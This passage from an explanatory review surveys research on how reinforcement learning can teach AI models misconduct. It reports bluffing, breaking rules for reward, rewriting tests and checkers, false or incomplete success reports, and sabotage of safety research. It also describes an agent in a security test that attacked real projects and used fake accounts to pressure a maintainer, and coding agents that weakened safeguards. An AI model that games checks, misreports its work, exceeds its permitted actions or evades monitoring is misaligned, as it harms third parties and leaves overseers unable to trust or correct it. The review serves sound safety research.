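If counterexamples work 70% of the time and earn 1 point, a reward of 0.5 points for the unverified answer gives a ratio of 1.4, which favours honesty, while a reward of 0.8 points gives a ratio of 0.875, which favours bluffing.

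Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, code review and school mathematics, where the safe answer was "I don't know". In all seven combinations of task and starting model, honesty never collapsed in a run with a ratio above 1. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also recovered. The checker rewards only valid proofs or counterexamples, so the model gets better at producing them, which raises p. If p rises before bluffs replace the honest attempts, the model ends up honest.

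They confirmed this with a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In one set of logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four with random rewards collapsed.

Developers can't solve the problem just by increasing the reward for honesty. At a ratio of 3, the two code models became so inclined to report bugs that they recognised only about half of the correct programs as correct, down from about three quarters or more before training. A better approach was to start with a large reward for honesty and reduce it once the model had improved. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept honesty at 67% or more at a ratio where it fell to between 4% and 15% under ordinary training.

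Under this rule, the same rewards could keep a model honest on easy reviews and teach it to bluff on hard ones. With rewards of 1 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 when counterexamples work 70% of the time, but only 0.2 when they work 10% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test a mixture of easy and hard reviews, and what the model learned on the easy ones might keep it honest on the hard ones. The risk matters for safety because a report that a system has no dangerous flaws is also an unverified answer, and the flaws that matter most may be very hard to demonstrate.

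The behavior was already present at a low rate before training. On the logic puzzles, the starting models gave the false answer in roughly 1% to 6% of the cases where it would later count as a bluff, and in the worst runs, training raised this to at least 97%. So selection is enough to explain the change. Some of the initial false answers were probably honest mistakes, but a mistake and a bluff receive the same reward.

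After the training, the collapsed models still held information that distinguished true claims from false ones, though their answers no longer reflected it. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before the training to tell the two apart. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a random true claim above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

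### Rule-breaking that produces real work

Training can also teach misconduct when the reward accurately measures useful work. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on how many requests an agent may send to an outside service. Every task could be finished within the rules, but at least one way of breaking them earned more reward than any permitted approach.

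Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter model either on the task reward alone or on the task reward minus 1 point whenever the model broke a rule. The table shows results from the task with the request limit.

| | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Finished without breaking a rule | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
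| Work done with a higher limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained on task reward alone did more real work even when it had permission for the extra requests. A developer who measured only output would therefore think it was the better model. Even when the tempting tasks made up only a quarter of the training mix, the model ended up breaking the request limit for profit in 47 of 48 attempts.

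In a software repair task, the misconduct was closer to ordinary cheating. The model learned to publish reports that didn't match the current state of the software. Its reported score approached the maximum, while it did far less repair.

Shen also counted violations in the base model. On the repair task, the base model broke the rules in 1 of 48 attempts and the trained model in all 48, as sharpening predicts. On nine tasks with a request limit, violations rose from 0 of 36 attempts to 32 of 36 after training, which Shen describes as the emergence of a new violation. But Shen picked these nine from a set of twelve by leaving out the three on which the base model had already broken the rule. Training probably spread this existing behavior to the other nine.

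A violation on a type of task where the base model had none would be better evidence of a new habit. Shen found one candidate, in which the model replaced the results of software checks by hand. The count rose from 0 of 24 to 2 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results with the penalty give some hope that good conduct also transfers. Shen took models trained on tasks with resource limits and tested them on a different task, where the rules about what evidence they needed changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89% of attempts, compared with 67% for the base model and 53% for the model trained on task reward alone. All three did the full amount of work.

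Other transfers were weaker. A model trained with the penalty on software repair broke spending limits for profit in 27% of attempts at a budgeting task, compared with 45% after training on task reward alone. But the base model's rate was 32%, so the penalty mostly kept training from increasing the violations. The penalty was also less effective at removing violations a model had already learned. A model that had learned to exceed the request limit still did so in 34 of 48 attempts after further training with the penalty.

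The penalty is difficult to use for hard-to-supervise work mainly because it depends on a program that detects every violation. Shen's results suggest that a model can apply what it learned from such penalties to unfamiliar rules. But every test task had its own detector, so the results don't show how the model behaves on tasks where violations go undetected.

### Changing how often the starting model cheats

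Counting how often a model cheats before and after training can't show that the early cheating caused the later cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by adding a little cheating to the starting models. The models solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target, but they can also cheat by editing the puzzle or the program that checks their answer.

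Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning, and six of them got better at the puzzle without ever learning to cheat. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, because the filter checked only whether each solution passed the test. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but after subsequent reinforcement learning, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated more than 96% of the time.

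This is strong evidence that a rare habit in the starting model can determine what training amplifies. The 7-billion-parameter model cheated by rewriting the test, as in its examples, while a smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. But Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after seeing a few examples.

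Counting spontaneous cheating can also miss what a model could do if asked. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on examples of exploits. The fine-tuning mostly made them more reliable at exploits they could already find when prompted to look. There were exceptions, such as replacing working code with a fake version, which two models managed only after fine-tuning. A good test of a base model should therefore include prompts that ask for the misconduct, to distinguish what the model can't do from what it doesn't do unprompted.

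### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that cheating on coding tests can spread to other behavior, which makes it a more serious problem. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents in its earlier training. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models.

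Once the model learned to cheat, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, and pretended to share its developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) describes the effect as strong and present across all evaluations. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which here meant permitting the cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the three. With it, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct didn't follow.

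Nothing in the coding tasks rewarded sabotage, so selection for reward can't by itself explain the spread from cheating to sabotage. A plausible explanation is that the model associates cheating with other bad traits. If cheats in human writing also tend to lie and betray people, training a model to cheat could bring out those traits too. Permission to cheat would break this association, because cheating with permission doesn't suggest bad character. On this account, reinforcement learning draws out behavior learned in pretraining, as the sharpening reading says, but that behavior extends far beyond what was rewarded.

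Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Cheating was easy to produce, but the wider misconduct varied a lot. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One run of a 7-billion-parameter model did this in 65% of attempts, and a second run did it in 39%. Rates were much lower on most other tests, and inoculation prompting didn't clearly help.

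Golechha and colleagues also looked at the models before reinforcement learning. The original models never used the exploits without a description of them. After training on synthetic documents about the exploits, the models used them very occasionally, and reinforcement learning then made two of the four models cheat reliably. Reinforcement learning therefore amplified a low rate of cheating that the documents had introduced. In two models, the documents alone also increased the wider misconduct, so reinforcement learning didn't cause all of it.

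In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on many different coding tasks with loopholes. They left out the documents and the hints. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, which suggests that they were already capable of cheating. The models also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no wider misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried instructions that called cheating a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. They had expected this to make the misconduct worse, but it made no difference.

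The researchers suspect that their models learned a collection of tricks without forming a general disposition. Synthetic documents, by contrast, may teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character. The training may also have been too short or too focused on software. Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they weren't immune to misalignment.

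No study has settled whether the base models already showed the wider misconduct at a low rate. Researchers typically run each test about a hundred times, which is too few to rule out a rate of 1% or 2%. An accurate count would show whether training created the misconduct, but it wouldn't fully explain why the misconduct became more common, since training didn't reward it.

The remedies also differ in how much supervision they need. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for cheating with inoculation prompting in a 4-billion-parameter model, and reports that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole. Penalties work only if somebody can detect the cheating. Inoculation prompting is more promising for hard-to-supervise work because it doesn't require detection, but developers have to guess what kind of misconduct the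 prompt should permit.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread from cheating to other misconduct and the remedy, inoculation prompting, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then asked whether developers could protect a model before it undergoes training they don't control. They fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests.

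This seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate, and approved of its own cheating, so a developer who questioned it before reinforcement learning would have expected the documents to make it safer. But once reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat, its average misconduct score was between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read the documents. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to link cheating with particular ethical opinions, a connection the model didn't already have, the trained model adopted those opinions. Replacing an old association seems to be harder than adding a new one.

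## How frontier models behave on hard-to-supervise work

Frontier models have had far more reinforcement learning than the models in those experiments, much of it on code and mathematics. Their developers now use them for research that has no known answers to check against. Records of that work are messier than an experiment, but they cover models trained on a scale that outside researchers can't reproduce.

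### OpenAI's agents on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates for August 1 to October 18 of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the software that runs a finished model and returns its answers.

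Ease of checking doesn't explain this spread well. A program can test much of serving code, such as whether it runs, how fast it is and whether the model's answers stay the same. Monitoring is less clear-cut, because the agent has to decide which odd readings matter, and a missed warning sign may go unnoticed for a long time. If agents did best where checking is easiest, they should have done better on serving code than on monitoring.

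Monitoring may just be easier work, since it is mostly reading and comparing, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system. Scores can also be high because problems are rare. If four monitoring jobs in five contain no problem, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 80% of the time but catches none of the real problems. The share of real problems that the agents caught would be more informative.

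The rise since March is also hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of delegated tasks that are easy rises from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate climbs from 24% to 45% without any change in the model. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide real progress.

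An earlier OpenAI report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, as The Rundown AI noted. This matters a lot for hard-to-supervise work, because the omitted tasks are probably the hardest to supervise. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail, and the other 30 are uncertain, a chart of the clear cases shows 50% success, while the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

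The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviews covered, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Open-ended research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters separately gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and further credits for running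 experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken. They then tested those ideas on small datasets, some hand-picked or synthetic, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

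Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, no review recommended acceptance, and many of the objections matched those the researchers later raised themselves. Current AI tools could therefore recognise much of what was wrong with the papers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than fixing the problems.

Both papers also broke explicit length limits, which a program can check instantly. This suggests that agents can struggle with long projects even where checking is easy, because they lose track of instructions.

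Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew they were grading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they aren't specific to one company's model or software. But developers have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

Models also show weaknesses in more recent tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests of AI models to longer, more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

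Bowkis and colleagues give designing an honesty test as an example of a hard-to-supervise task, and designing an evaluation is much like that. But models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar".

Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capability index. None of them, including the two at the top of that index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

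All this is good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Nobody has a common scale for the two kinds of task, and the METR ratings suggest that open-ended performance is rising too. The two kinds of task also differ in length, since a research project lasts days and many coding tests take hours. A fairer test would compare equally long tasks that differ only in how easily someone can check the result.

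The gap is consistent with both readings of reinforcement learning. On the sharpening reading, the base model may already have good research judgement that training on checkable tasks rarely draws out. On the expansion reading, training may have built new abilities in code and mathematics but not research judgement.

Running the base model many times would normally help to decide between them, but measuring pass@k requires grading each attempt. A program can grade 1,000 answers to a contest problem in seconds, while each research paper in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment needed an expert who could spend days reviewing it. At two days per review, grading 100 attempts at one question would take 200 days of expert time. The sharpening hypothesis is therefore hardest to test on work that is slow to grade, which is also where the answer matters most for deciding whether to trust a model.

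### Cheating and false reports on impossible tasks

Researchers can measure dishonesty by giving a model a task that nobody can complete, such as making a program pass tests that contradict each other. An honest model should report that the task can't be done. Any claim of success is false, so the researcher doesn't have to inspect the work closely.

Bowkis and colleagues cite results of this kind from system cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In 29% of attempts, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the task. The figures measure different behaviours in different tests, so they don't show which model is more honest. Bowkis and colleagues add that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, though many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

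Training that rewards only success could produce this pattern. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's rule, an honest attempt at an impossible task earns nothing, so bluffing is the better strategy if it has even a small chance of getting past the checker. However, the system card figures don't show that such training caused this behaviour in Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It could also come from pretraining.

Most real tasks are possible, so these rates don't estimate how often a model misleads its users. But they suggest how much a modest rate of false reporting could matter. Suppose an agent completes 46 tasks out of 100 and falsely claims success on 29% of the 54 it fails. It would report about 62 successes, about a quarter of them false. The true rate of false claims on ordinary failures may be much lower, but a user who can't check the work can't tell which reports are false.

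Models can also mislead by leaving things out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests were more likely to omit obstacles that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced the omissions, so the models were evidently able to report such obstacles. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because a reviewer can verify a claim in a report but has to know the task well to notice what the report leaves out.

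### A security test that reached real people

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could attack computer systems. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet.

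Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5, leaving one among the other 79. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict cyberattacks were off. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

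A program can easily check whether an agent has found a flag, but that check doesn't show whom the agent attacked along the way. Checking whether the agent stayed within the task's limits therefore required separate supervision.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation, both letting the model act and asking it directly about the scope of the task and the likely effects of an attack. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It also often wrote that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. The targets in the replay were simulated, but the model had reasoned the same way in July, when its targets were real.

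The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model knowingly chose to do harm. A direct question draws the model's attention to the harm, whereas an agent in the middle of a long task has much else to process. Either way, a developer can't rely on a model's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do. Similarly, in Jose and Stastny's experiment, the model's favourable statements about reward hacking didn't prevent wider misconduct after reinforcement learning.

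Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder by misleading monitors that read the model's reasoning.

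Monitoring of this kind also depends on models writing down their reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without visible text closely tracks progress in pretraining. A limit on capabilities set by pretraining would therefore not by itself keep models' reasoning readable.

### Causes and uncounted failures

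Newer models behaved better in the replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater tendency to recognise tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves on other work.

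Finding the cause of bad behaviour is no easier. A frontier model has gone through pretraining, usually some mid-training, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning, and its instructions and tools also affect what it does. Two successive models can differ in all of these. To measure what reinforcement learning on checkable tasks contributes, a developer would have to train copies of one model with and without it and give both the same tests. Such experiments have shown that training on tasks with loopholes can lead to misconduct beyond cheating, but the incidents at AISI and OpenAI involved no such comparison.

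Incident counts also include only failures that someone noticed. Unusual network traffic exposed the agents at AISI, so an agent with less conspicuous traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. Agents can make failures harder to detect. EconoTimes mentions an October 20 OpenAI report about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

This makes comparisons between models risky. Suppose two models each make 20 false claims in 100 reports, and reviewers catch 15 of the first model's and 5 of the second's. The second model would look three times as honest, but its false claims are only harder to spot. Testing models on impossible tasks avoids this problem because every claim of success is false, but somebody has to know that the task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected errors in alignment research where nobody has that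 knowledge.

Researchers could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they find about 60%, so catching 30 real errors would suggest there are about 50 in total. This assumes real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If models make errors that people wouldn't think to plant, the true number could be much higher.
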